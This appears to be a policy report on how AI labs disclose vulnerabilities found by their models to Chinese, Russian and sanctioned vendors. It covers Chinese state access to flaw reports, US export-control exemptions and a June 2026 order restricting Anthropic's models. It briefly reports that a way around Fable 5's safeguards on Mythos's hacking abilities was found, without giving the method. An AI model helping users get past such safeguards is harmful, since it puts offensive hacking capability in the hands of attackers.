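The government's head start depends on how fast the vendor writes a patch. Nobody has published a reliable figure for China. Cary and Del Rosso cite data from the security company Mandiant that puts the delay between report and patch at nine days in 2018–2019, mostly for products outside China. The closest documented case for an AI-era report is Imagination, the Chinese-backed British chip designer that took 84 to 101 days to fix Google's reports. If the vendor files with MIIT on the second day, the head start is:

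| Patch arrives after | MIIT's head start over the patch |
|---|---|
| 9 days (Mandiant's figure) | 7 days |
| 30 days (Anthropic's deadline for serious flaws from January 2027) | 28 days |
| 84–101 days (Imagination) | 82–99 days |
| 90 days (the usual deadline) | 88 days |

Anthropic's shorter deadline would cut the head start by about two thirds, but only if the vendor could meet it. If Tenda needed 60 days to fix a flaw, Anthropic would publish it on day 30, and any criminal, not just MIIT, could learn of it before it was patched.

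China also seems slow to install patches. In August 2026 researchers at a Californian security company used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language that about 70% of websites use. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026) gives figures from Censys, a company that scans the internet. A week after the flaw became public, the United States had patched more than a quarter of its potentially vulnerable services and China only 4%. These figures cover one flaw over one week, but they suggest that a lab's report to a Chinese vendor could take a long time to protect the Chinese hospitals and banks that use the vendor's software.

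### Whether the state uses the reports for attacks

The Chinese government says the rules are defensive. When MIIT published a first draft in 2019, it said the rules were meant to manage flaws better, get them patched promptly and protect networks (translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form*, 2019). Under Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law, departments may use what they learn while protecting networks only for "safeguarding cybersecurity". Read literally, this would forbid them to hand a reported flaw to spies.

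Some of the system helps with defence. The MIIT database for mobile apps has a team that helps companies repair their code. Cary and Del Rosso also think the reports could help Chinese security firms detect attacks before a patch exists, if the firms can read them. American security firms generally don't learn of a flaw until it gets a CVE identifier or is used in an attack on a customer.

Article 32 is a weak safeguard, though. Article 30 of the same law requires network operators to help the police and national security agencies, and China has published no counterpart to the American charter for deciding which flaws to keep secret. The 2021 rules themselves encourage people to report flaws to several government databases, including CNNVD, the MSS database that belongs to the China Information Security Assessment Center.

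The MSS has probably misused that database before. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future compared the database's publication dates with those of other catalogues and concluded that the MSS was likely passing severe flaws to its hackers and delaying publication in the meantime. CNNVD's monthly reports now go back only to November 2017, the month Recorded Future published its findings. Cary and Del Rosso say the MSS wiped the older data from the site.

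CNNVD still gets a steady supply of vulnerabilities. In 2023 it had 151 companies as "technical support units", up from 15 in 2016, each with a quota. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Across all tiers, the companies must employ at least 1,190 researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year. Cary and Del Rosso say the MSS "almost certainly" evaluates these flaws for offensive use. However, the flaws come from security companies, so this is little evidence of what happens to a report that Tenda files with MIIT.

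The main evidence that China uses these reports for hacking is an apparent rise in Chinese groups' use of zero-days after 2021. Microsoft's annual security report for 2022 described the increase and called it a "likely" result of the new disclosure rules. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) concluded that fears of stockpiling had "likely been realised". But Microsoft had less than a year of data, and the increase could have other causes. *Not Out of Control* (Herpig, 2026) reports that China also buys exploits for large operations. Chinese companies could also learn of unpatched flaws from abroad, for instance through Microsoft's early-notice programme for security firms.

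A drop in the number of flaws China publishes is also suspicious. CNVD's section on industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Flaws that MIIT passed to manufacturers should eventually have appeared in CNVD once they were patched, so Cary and Del Rosso infer that the manufacturers weren't getting the reports. One foreign manufacturer told them that it was sending the ministry flaws it found in its own products but receiving none that others had found in them, and that reports from China had fallen sharply. The state may have been keeping these flaws for attacks. Rivalry between the agencies could also explain part of the drop, and some researchers may have stopped reporting because they could no longer publish.

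Other accounts state the conclusion with very different degrees of confidence:

| Source | What it says about the use of reported flaws |
|---|---|
| USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress | The MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government |
| Cary and Del Rosso | Bodies with ties to hacking have access, and the rise in zero-days suggests that they use it |
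| The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* | The government shares the flaws with state-sponsored hackers |
| Recorded Future (2023) | China's vulnerability policy likely helps state groups share exploits |
| Herpig | The state stockpiles reported flaws for selective use |

The Record's article on Cary and Del Rosso's study left out the study's caution. The study documents that the organisations on the list have access, then argues from their incentives that they "would be negligent if they did not utilize their access". The argument is reasonable, and an American agency in the same position would probably use its access too. But none of these accounts traces a particular flaw from a vendor's report to MIIT to its use in an attack. Foreign manufacturers that file with the ministry could supply better evidence by comparing how often attackers used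 the filed flaws with how often they used similar flaws patched without filing.

The evidence is weaker still for flaws in Chinese products, since Microsoft and other Western analysts mostly watch attacks on Western customers and software. The MSS's interest would also vary with the product. The state has a strong reason to want flaws in Kylin's own code fixed, but Chinese officials would face much the same choice over a flaw in a Hikvision camera as the American review board does.

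Chinese spies who wanted to get into a Hikvision camera in Washington might not need a lab's report, because they could ask the company for help under Article 30. But an unpatched flaw would let them break in without involving Hikvision's staff, and a detected attack would look like the work of any hacker who had found the same bug. The report would still be useful to them, though probably less useful than one about a Cisco router.

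### What Chinese vendors publish

The Chinese rules have not cut Chinese products off from the international CVE catalogue, and a lab that reports a flaw to a Chinese company can often see the outcome there. Mosk counted 2,099 flaws in Chinese firms' products published between October 2025 and September 2026. Of these, 94% had a CVE identifier. The other 122 appeared only in China's national database, which releases such entries in irregular batches.

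However, much of this publication comes from outside the vendors. Huawei and ZTE issue identifiers for flaws in their own products, but VulDB, an independent catalogue, issued 44% of the identifiers for flaws in the Chinese firms' products on behalf of researchers, roughly 870 in a year. A researcher can use VulDB without the vendor's cooperation, so a lab whose report went unanswered could still publish the flaw under a recognised identifier.

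Chinese companies are also rarely credited in public with finding their own flaws. Mosk could attribute 0.2% of their flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 to the vendor's own security team, compared with 13.3% for the firms that later joined Project Glasswing. The count includes only flaws with an explicit statement of who found them, so both figures understate internal work. Chinese vendors may be finding many more flaws and reporting them only to MIIT, whose platform does not publish what it receives. So a lab can't tell from the catalogue alone how well a company like Tenda looks after its code.

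China does not seem to have tightened its control over publication after Glasswing's launch. Mosk found that Chinese firms then published more of their own flaws, while the share that came through independent catalogues did not change.

### Russia's state database

Russia's Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC) keeps a national list of vulnerabilities and certifies security products for government use. Unlike China's MIIT, which is a civilian ministry, FSTEC answers to the defence ministry, so a flaw that reaches it has reached part of the military establishment.

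Much less is known about how a report reaches FSTEC. Russia has no widely known counterpart to China's two-day reporting rule for all vendors. A company such as the maker of Astra Linux depends on state customers and FSTEC's approval, so it would have a commercial reason to tell the agency about a serious flaw quickly. One can only guess whether FSTEC then shares unpatched flaws with Russia's intelligence services.

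The international catalogue is also much less useful for Russia. Mosk found only ten Russian vendors with any CVE identifiers between January 2024 and October 2026. An American lab that reported a flaw to a Russian company would probably have to read the company's release notes or test the updated product to learn whether the flaw had been fixed.

### What Chinese AI finds in Western products

Chinese AI companies now find flaws in Western software, so American vendors also depend on Chinese finders. Z.ai, the Beijing lab behind the GLM models, opened a disclosure site in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. They include flaws in the Linux kernel and in widely used projects from Apache and VMware, an American maker of virtual machine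 software.

Z.ai announced the site alongside GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, Z.ai's own comparison put it third, behind those same two American models, whereas its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored far below Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's ability makes it more likely that a Chinese searcher will rediscover a flaw an American lab is still holding. Z.ai at first gave the model only to selected security partners and delayed the public release of its weights (the files needed to run it) by two weeks. It acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model after the release.

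Qihoo 360, one of China's largest security companies, made similar claims that spring. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that the company's AI system helped it find close to 1,000 flaws, over 50 of them high-severity, in products including Windows, Microsoft Office and Android. The company used the system to help win the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. It said an AI agent took minutes to find a critical Office flaw, CVE-2026-32190, that had gone unnoticed for about eight years.

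Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, examined the claims and judged 360's system significant but short of Mythos. He considered it closer to Google's Big Sleep, because it speeds up separate stages of the work but does not run the whole search itself. 360 also claimed to have found a second flaw, CVE-2026-24293 in the core of Windows, but Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. 360 may have exaggerated, or it may have found the flaw independently and reported it late or not at all, which would be more worrying for Microsoft.

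The public record of who heard about these flaws, and when, is very thin:

| Claim | Evidence that the vendor knew | Date of notice |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's 2,400 flaws | Z.ai has a disclosure site, but Axios names no recipients | Unknown |
| 360's Office flaw | It has a CVE identifier, and Microsoft issues those for its own products | Unknown |
| 360's Windows flaw | Microsoft credits other finders | Unknown |
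| 360's remaining flaws | None in SecurityWeek's account | Unknown |

The Office flaw's identifier shows that Microsoft knew about the flaw by the time it published the record, but not that 360 was the first to tell Microsoft or that Microsoft heard before the Chinese government did.

Chinese law would allow either order. As finders, Z.ai and 360 may report a flaw in VMware's code to its owner, the American company Broadcom, because the ban on telling foreigners has an exception for the vendor. The rules encourage them to tell MIIT and the MSS's database as well, and Alibaba's experience gives them a reason to tell MIIT early. According to SecurityWeek's summary, Benincasa says private companies and researchers must report flaws to the government before they disclose them publicly. That is a little stronger than the text of the rules, which don't clearly impose this duty on a researcher who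 waits until the vendor has fixed the flaw. Benincasa is probably right that, in practice, much of the best Chinese research reaches the state early.

AI could make that flow much larger. Z.ai's 2,400 flaws already exceed the 1,955 that the MSS requires each year from all 151 companies in its programme. A security company with access to GLM-5.3 could meet its quota with far fewer researchers, and could do so with flaws in American products. It might also see more value in keeping those flaws in the country. In 2017 Qihoo 360's chief executive called software vulnerabilities "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China".

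So far, though, Chinese researchers have reported many flaws to foreign companies. War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* found that they contributed 27% of the vulnerabilities reported to the bug bounty programmes of Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android between 2017 and 2023. Z.ai has also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. A maintainer who accepts gets free help from a strong model, but can't know whether MIIT received the list of flaws first.

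## Export controls and sanctions on sending vulnerability details abroad

American law can also stop a lab from reporting a flaw to a Chinese company. The Commerce Department controls exports of software and technical information as well as physical goods, so an email about a bug can count as an export. Since 2019, Americans have needed the department's permission to send almost anything to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment.

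An American lab may tell Huawei about a flaw in Huawei's network equipment despite export restrictions on the company, because the Commerce Department wrote an exemption for such reports. The exemption probably doesn't cover Huawei's phones or a patch the lab has written, and it doesn't apply to Hikvision, which is under similar restrictions. A wilful violation of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a lab's lawyers are likely to read unclear wording cautiously.

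### How bug reports became exempt

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, added controls related to "intrusion software". The term roughly means software that gets past a device's defences to take data or run an attacker's commands, which includes many exploits. The new controls restricted the technology for developing exploits and the systems that deliver and command them, but not the exploits themselves.

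The control on technology alarmed security researchers, because anyone who explains a new exploit to a foreign vendor also explains how to develop one. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed matching American rules and received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said the draft covered far more than intended and could cripple legitimate research, according to BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Google and Facebook were among the objectors, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure group disclose.io.

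The United States dropped the draft and reopened negotiations with the other members, with help from Katie Moussouris. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or to respond to a cyber incident. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the exemption to American rules in October 2021, and its *Information Security Controls* (2022) settled the details the following May.

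Under these rules, vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, so that they can resolve it. The definition doesn't mention the vendor's nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) state that a researcher needs no authorisation under the rule to disclose an exploit privately to a vendor outside the United States, even if nobody plans to publish the exploit.

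A report could also include an item the rule does control, such as a toolkit for delivering and managing exploits. BIS created a licence exception for such items. Its current text, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, would let a lab send the toolkit to a private Chinese vendor for vulnerability disclosure, but not to a Chinese government body. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) points out that the separate exemption for technology applies to governments too. So a lab could explain an exploit to CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, but would need a licence to send it the toolkit.

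China's two-day reporting rule makes this distinction harder to apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered the case of an American who wants to train a partner company's security staff in a restricted country such as China. The training needs a licence if government officials will attend and may see controlled items. By the same reasoning, a lab might need a licence to send Tenda a toolkit if the lab expects the toolkit to reach the Chinese industry ministry.

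ACE is also unavailable if the exporter has reason to know that somebody will use the item to break into systems without permission. A lab could argue that the evidence of Chinese hackers using reported flaws is mostly circumstantial, but a prosecutor could cite the same evidence against the lab. The simplest solution is to leave out the toolkit, since a vendor rarely needs one to fix a bug.

### What counts as an export

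The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology. They don't cover services as such, so advice falls under them only if it conveys controlled information. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. The regulations use "required" instead of "necessary".

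It is debatable whether a bug report meets that definition. A one-sentence report that a router crashes when it receives an overlong password is an observation about an existing product, but a ten-page analysis of the faulty code could well be information that Huawei needs to develop corrected firmware.

BIS classifies software and technology that is subject to the EAR but not on the control list as EAR99, a category that also includes most ordinary consumer goods. Americans can usually send EAR99 items to China without a licence, unless the recipient or the intended use triggers a separate restriction. Exploits are EAR99, and so is technology shared for vulnerability disclosure.

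The EAR does not cover published information, so once a lab has posted the details of a flaw publicly, Huawei may read them. The same is true of a patch in a public open-source project, so export law hardly affects Huawei's access to Linux kernel fixes. A lab could also publish a flaw in Huawei's own code, but then attackers would learn of it at the same time as Huawei. Coordinated disclosure is meant to prevent this, yet publishing is the legally safest option for the lab.

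A lawyer might argue that the fundamental research exclusion in the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) covers private reports to a vendor, since it covers some work that researchers intend to publish and most labs plan to publish the flaws they report. But the exclusion is meant for research that people share openly, and agreeing with the vendor to delay publication could weaken the argument.

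Sharing information can count as an export even if the information never leaves the country. If a lab in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. This causes little trouble for ordinary bug-hunting, because License Exception ACE permits most deemed exports of exploit technology, including to Chinese citizens who don't act for a government.

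### Huawei's listing and its exemption

The Entity List names foreign organisations that American officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on 16 May 2019 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019), and by August 2020 the list included 153 Huawei companies. Anyone sending these companies an item subject to the EAR needs a licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

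The general exemption for vulnerability disclosure does not remove this restriction, because it moves the technology off the control list and into EAR99, and Huawei's listing also covers EAR99 items. BIS also warns that ACE may be unavailable when the recipient is on the Entity List.

Commerce dealt with the problem within days of listing Huawei by issuing a temporary general licence, which allowed certain dealings with the company without individual permission. Davis Wright Tremaine's *BIS Issues Temporary General License Giving Huawei* (2019) quotes the part on vulnerability disclosure, which let Americans tell Huawei about flaws in its products as part of security research critical to existing networks and equipment, "as well as handsets". Other parts of the licence let companies maintain existing networks and support phones already in use.

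In March 2020 BIS asked whether it should keep extending this licence and received 25 comments. All 13 companies and trade associations that responded wanted it to continue. Some warned that up to a quarter of American rural carriers used Huawei equipment, and that phones without security updates would put their owners and the networks they connected to at risk. The other 12 commenters, all individuals or anonymous, strongly criticised Huawei or the licence.

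The temporary licence ended that August. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) kept only the licence's provision on vulnerability disclosure and made it permanent as "footnote 2" to the Entity List. The bureau called the comments on cybersecurity particularly persuasive and said the footnote would further American national security.

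Footnote 2 exempts a disclosure from the Entity List's licence requirement if it meets these conditions:

- The lab sends only "information regarding security vulnerabilities" in items that Huawei owns, possesses or controls.
- The disclosure relates to ongoing security research that is critical to keeping existing networks and equipment reliable.
- The network is already running and belongs to a third party, such as a phone company, that uses it to serve customers.

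The 2020 wording leaves out handsets, which suggests they aren't covered, especially since BIS ended the separate permission to support existing phones at the same time. A lawyer could still argue that a phone is "equipment". The ownership condition is also awkward, because a phone company that buys a Huawei router owns it. Commerce presumably meant Huawei's products in general, and Huawei would normally still own the software inside.

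The exemption very probably still stands. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described it as permanent, and the bureau's later *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List; Correction* applied it to Huawei's cloud business in Brazil. No repeal has come to light. But Commerce changes the Entity List often, so a lab should check Huawei's current entry before relying on the exemption.

### A description, an exploit and a patch

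Suppose a lab's model finds a serious flaw in a Huawei router that a Kenyan phone company uses. The lab writes a description of the flaw, and the model produces a working exploit and a proposed patch. The description, the exploit and the patch each have a different legal status.

The lab may send the description. If it counts as technology for developing intrusion software, the exemption for vulnerability disclosure takes it off the control list. Footnote 2 then removes the requirement created by Huawei's listing. White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions* (2020) notes that the ordinary export rules still apply to anything sent under the footnote, but they add no obstacle to sending a description.

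The exploit is a harder case. BIS leaves exploits off the control list, so the ordinary rules don't require a licence. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* says this is true even of an exploit that can deliver other exploits. But the exploit is still an EAR99 item, so sending it to Huawei requires a licence unless it counts as "information regarding security vulnerabilities".

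A lawyer for the lab could argue that a short proof of concept is the clearest way to convey the flaw, and that BIS treats sharing exploits as a normal part of disclosure. A more cautious lawyer would answer that software and technology are separate categories under the EAR, and that a footnote about information doesn't cover a program. The lab could reduce the risk by describing the attack steps in words and letting Huawei's engineers write their own test. If the exploit were designed for military use, the State Department's stricter arms-export rules might apply instead.

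The patch has the weakest legal position, although it is the part least useful to an attacker. Winston & Strawn's *BIS Extends Huawei Temporary General License and Clarifies Certain Limitations* shows that the 2019 licence covered patching under the heading for maintaining existing networks. BIS deliberately let that heading expire in 2020, even though one commenter had stressed that Huawei and other companies need to work together on patches. This history suggests that sending Huawei replacement code requires a licence, which officials would presumably refuse.

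However, there is a reasonable argument that suggesting a fix counts as vulnerability disclosure, because the official definition includes analysing a flaw with the vendor in order to resolve it, and a useful analysis often points to the remedy. Telling Huawei to check the length of a password before copying it into memory looks like information about the flaw, while two hundred lines of finished code look much more like software.

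Anthropic attaches its model's suggested patches to its reports, but would have to leave the patches out of reports to Huawei. This would probably matter little to Huawei, whose engineers know their own code and can write the fix. It would matter more to a small vendor with few security staff.

### Other listed companies and Treasury sanctions

Footnote 2 covers only Huawei and its listed affiliates, not Hikvision, which Commerce put on the Entity List in October 2019. A lab that wanted to report a flaw in a Hikvision camera would therefore have to argue that its description of the flaw isn't subject to the EAR at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security has written that information about the discovery of a vulnerability "is also not controlled", which gives this argument some support. But that answer concerned the cyber rule, and the bureau warns in the same document that the Entity List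 can independently require a licence.

Footnote 2 also counts against the lab. Officials wrote it so that the Entity List would not hinder disclosures to Huawei, which implies that the list would otherwise have hindered at least some of them. The lab could apply for a licence to tell Hikvision, but the decision might easily come after a 30-day disclosure deadline.

More companies could soon be in Hikvision's position. In September 2025, Commerce issued a rule that extends the restrictions to unlisted foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed ones (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Commerce suspended the rule that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, a lab will have to find out who owns a small Chinese router brand before sending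 it a private report.

Treasury Department sanctions, which are separate from export controls, may also restrict reports to Russian vendors. In April 2021 the department sanctioned Positive Technologies, a Russian company that makes firewalls and other security products, for supporting Russian intelligence. Americans may not provide goods or services to a company under such sanctions without the Treasury's permission. A free bug report might count as a service, since it saves the company the cost of finding the flaw.

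The Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials" from these sanctions. According to Harvard Law Review, the exemption covers materials that already exist. A public advisory would fit that description, but a private report that a lab writes for Positive Technologies would fit it much less well. Commerce's rules can apply on top of the Treasury's. According to eCFR's *Control Policy*, exporters also need authorisation when a party to the deal is sanctioned under certain programmes.

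A Russian vendor that isn't on any list is easier to contact, but doing so still carries risks. Since September 2024 the Treasury has barred Americans from supplying IT consultancy and design services to anyone in Russia. A short bug report probably wouldn't count as consultancy, but weeks of help with a redesign might. Commerce also restricts any item subject to the EAR that is intended for a Russian military user. A lab's lawyers would have to consider that rule if the lab knew the vendor would pass its report to FSTEC, which answers to the defence ministry.

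The table gives the most likely position for a private report. Anything the lab publishes is outside the EAR.

| Recipient | Description of the flaw | Working exploit | Proposed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese vendor on no US list | Allowed | Allowed | Usually allowed |
| Huawei, for a flaw in a working telecoms network | Allowed | Unclear | Probably needs a licence |
| Huawei, for a flaw in a phone | Unclear | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
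| Hikvision | Unclear | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Positive Technologies | Risky without Treasury permission | Needs permission | Needs permission |

Most Chinese vendors belong in the first row, so export law would rarely stop a lab from telling them about a flaw. It has more effect on the large, politically sensitive companies whose equipment is used in networks and public buildings around the world.

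### The June 2026 order on Mythos and Fable

How export controls and sanctions apply depends on what a lab sends and who receives it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department also restricted the use of the AI models themselves.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign employees at its American offices.

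*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had told Anthropic they had learned of a way around the safeguards in Fable 5, which was built on Mythos. The safeguards were meant to keep ordinary users from using Mythos's hacking abilities. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reported that an Amazon researcher found the method and the company's chief executive passed it on.

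Anthropic replied that the method worked in only one instance, and that it could draw similar results from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 requirement. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Policy Pulse* reported that the partners were roughly 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but the government did not publish the list. Fable 5 remained blocked until Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

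Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Lutnick cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and a regulation on exports that could help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review found the choice of regulation odd, because the order applied to foreigners from every country and Commerce didn't explain which military-intelligence uses it feared. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern a factual basis, but called a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

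*Policy Pulse* compared the episode with the fight over the Wassenaar controls, which took four years and ended with a public exemption for defenders. In 2026 Commerce acted first, published no technical threshold and offered no visible way to appeal. Moussouris again opposed the controls, arguing that asking an AI model to "fix this code" is fundamentally defensive and that nobody can cleanly isolate that ability. Officials could answer that the same ability also helps a user find the flaw, and that they couldn't spend four years debating a bypass that people might already be using.

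### Whether a model's answer is an export

The withdrawal did not resolve the basic legal question of whether a lab exports anything when someone in another country sends a prompt to a model on an American server and gets a reply. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but the withdrawal may mean that no court decides the point.

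Commerce's letter treated access to the model as the export. Most existing guidance conflicts with that position. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Under the cyber rule's FAQs, a security tester who runs a hacking tool from an American server against a foreign client's network has likewise not exported it. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

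Commerce's best reply probably rests on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Someone who can copy a model's abilities this way arguably receives the technology. Harvard Law Review rejects this argument by comparing models with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the regulations don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

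The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, which Harvard Law Review also discusses. An individual answer might count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop something the EAR regulate. This theory avoids the dispute over access, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it doesn't fit the June letter well, since Lutnick restricted the models and didn't identify any controlled information in their output.

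Rozenshtein's theory would change little for a lab that reports a flaw to the vendor of the affected product. The report already sends information across a border, and the exemptions depend on its content, purpose and recipient, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it. Huawei could receive an AI-written description of a router flaw on the same terms as one written by a human researcher.

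The theory would matter far more for customers who find flaws themselves. Suppose a freelance researcher in China gets around Anthropic's ban on users there and asks Claude how to develop an exploit for a Cisco router. The researcher isn't responsible for fixing Cisco's products, so the exemption for vulnerability disclosure wouldn't apply, and Anthropic might have exported controlled technology without knowing it. If an engineer at Cisco's office in Shanghai asked the same question to fix the router, the answer would probably be exempt. A lab can't reliably tell from a prompt which kind of user is asking, so it would have to check identities or refuse more questions.

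If access to a model counted as an export, the controls would hinder a lab while it was still looking for flaws, because it would need licences for the foreign staff who run its most capable models and check their findings. Between 12 and 26 June, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully have used Mythos 5 for this work without a licence. A long restriction of this kind would reduce the number of flaws that labs find and report to vendors everywhere, including American ones.

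Commerce has since made a rule on remote access to computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced it on 15 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, could slow a Chinese lab's search for flaws by limiting the chips it can rent, but it doesn't directly restrict an American lab's bug reports.

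Commerce could restrict those reports more directly with another "is informed" letter. If officials could tie a report to a risk such as Chinese military intelligence, they could privately tell a lab that it needs a licence to send unpublished technical details to a vendor such as Tenda. The lab could contest whether a bug report is subject to the EAR, but in the meantime it would have to hold the report back or risk prosecution.

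## How intelligence agencies can intervene in a lab's disclosures

Suppose OpenAI finds a flaw in a Hikvision camera that the NSA already uses to watch a Chinese naval base. A report to Hikvision would eventually end that operation, so the NSA would want to learn of the finding early and delay or stop the report. American agencies now have several ways to see labs' findings early. There is much less evidence that they delay reports, and apparently no public case of an agency stopping an AI lab from telling a foreign vendor about a flaw.

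Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to the state, and the Ministry of State Security (MSS) has access to at least some of those reports. The American arrangements are mostly voluntary, so the influence of US agencies over a lab's disclosures depends largely on how easily the lab can refuse.

### Early access to the models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which AI models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The director consults CISA, the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity) and others, and bases the decision on classified tests.

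A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Labs also have reasons to cooperate. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that engaging early could give a developer credibility with national security agencies and some influence over who becomes a trusted partner.

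A lot can be done with a new model in thirty days, as Project Glasswing's first weeks showed. If the NSA got access thirty days before Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, it could search a large amount of code before any defender did. It would have to put any zero-days it found through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), but the lab would have no vote and might never learn what its model had found.

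The lab could try to bargain over this, since the order allows for "use, and nondisclosure requirements" on the government's access but doesn't specify what they are. A lab could ask officials to tell the vendor about any flaw they find during the 30 days, or at least to bar offensive use in that period, though the order requires neither.

### Gold Eagle

The order also required the Treasury Secretary to set up, within 30 days, a clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House (2026) launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun receiving reports. Its job is to coordinate scanning, check findings, decide which flaws to fix first and distribute patches. Companies join voluntarily, and Gold Eagle can't order a vendor to fix anything.

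The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, and the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA support it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not yet named an agency to run it from day to day or explained how it would protect sensitive data. CISA said in August that it was helping to run the clearinghouse.

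Gold Eagle receives reports through VINCE, an existing platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research organisation. Automated tools analyse and rank the reports, then send them to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which can contact the vendor. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that Gold Eagle adds to CISA's existing disclosure programme and doesn't replace it. A lab's report about a Tenda router could therefore reach Tenda. But the launch announcement is about protecting American infrastructure, with no mention of foreign vendors.

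Anthropic agreed to join the clearinghouse and to give officials advance access to its reports on cyber threats. The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* points out that the company did so just after its dispute with the same administration over export controls. Anthropic had just had to switch off its best models, so it had an obvious reason to be helpful, though the timing may be a coincidence.

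The executive order says that the clearinghouse "deconflicts" scanning but doesn't define the word. In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official said the aim was to avoid wasting resources on scanning for or fixing the same flaws twice. This is sensible, given how many duplicate reports maintainers already receive.

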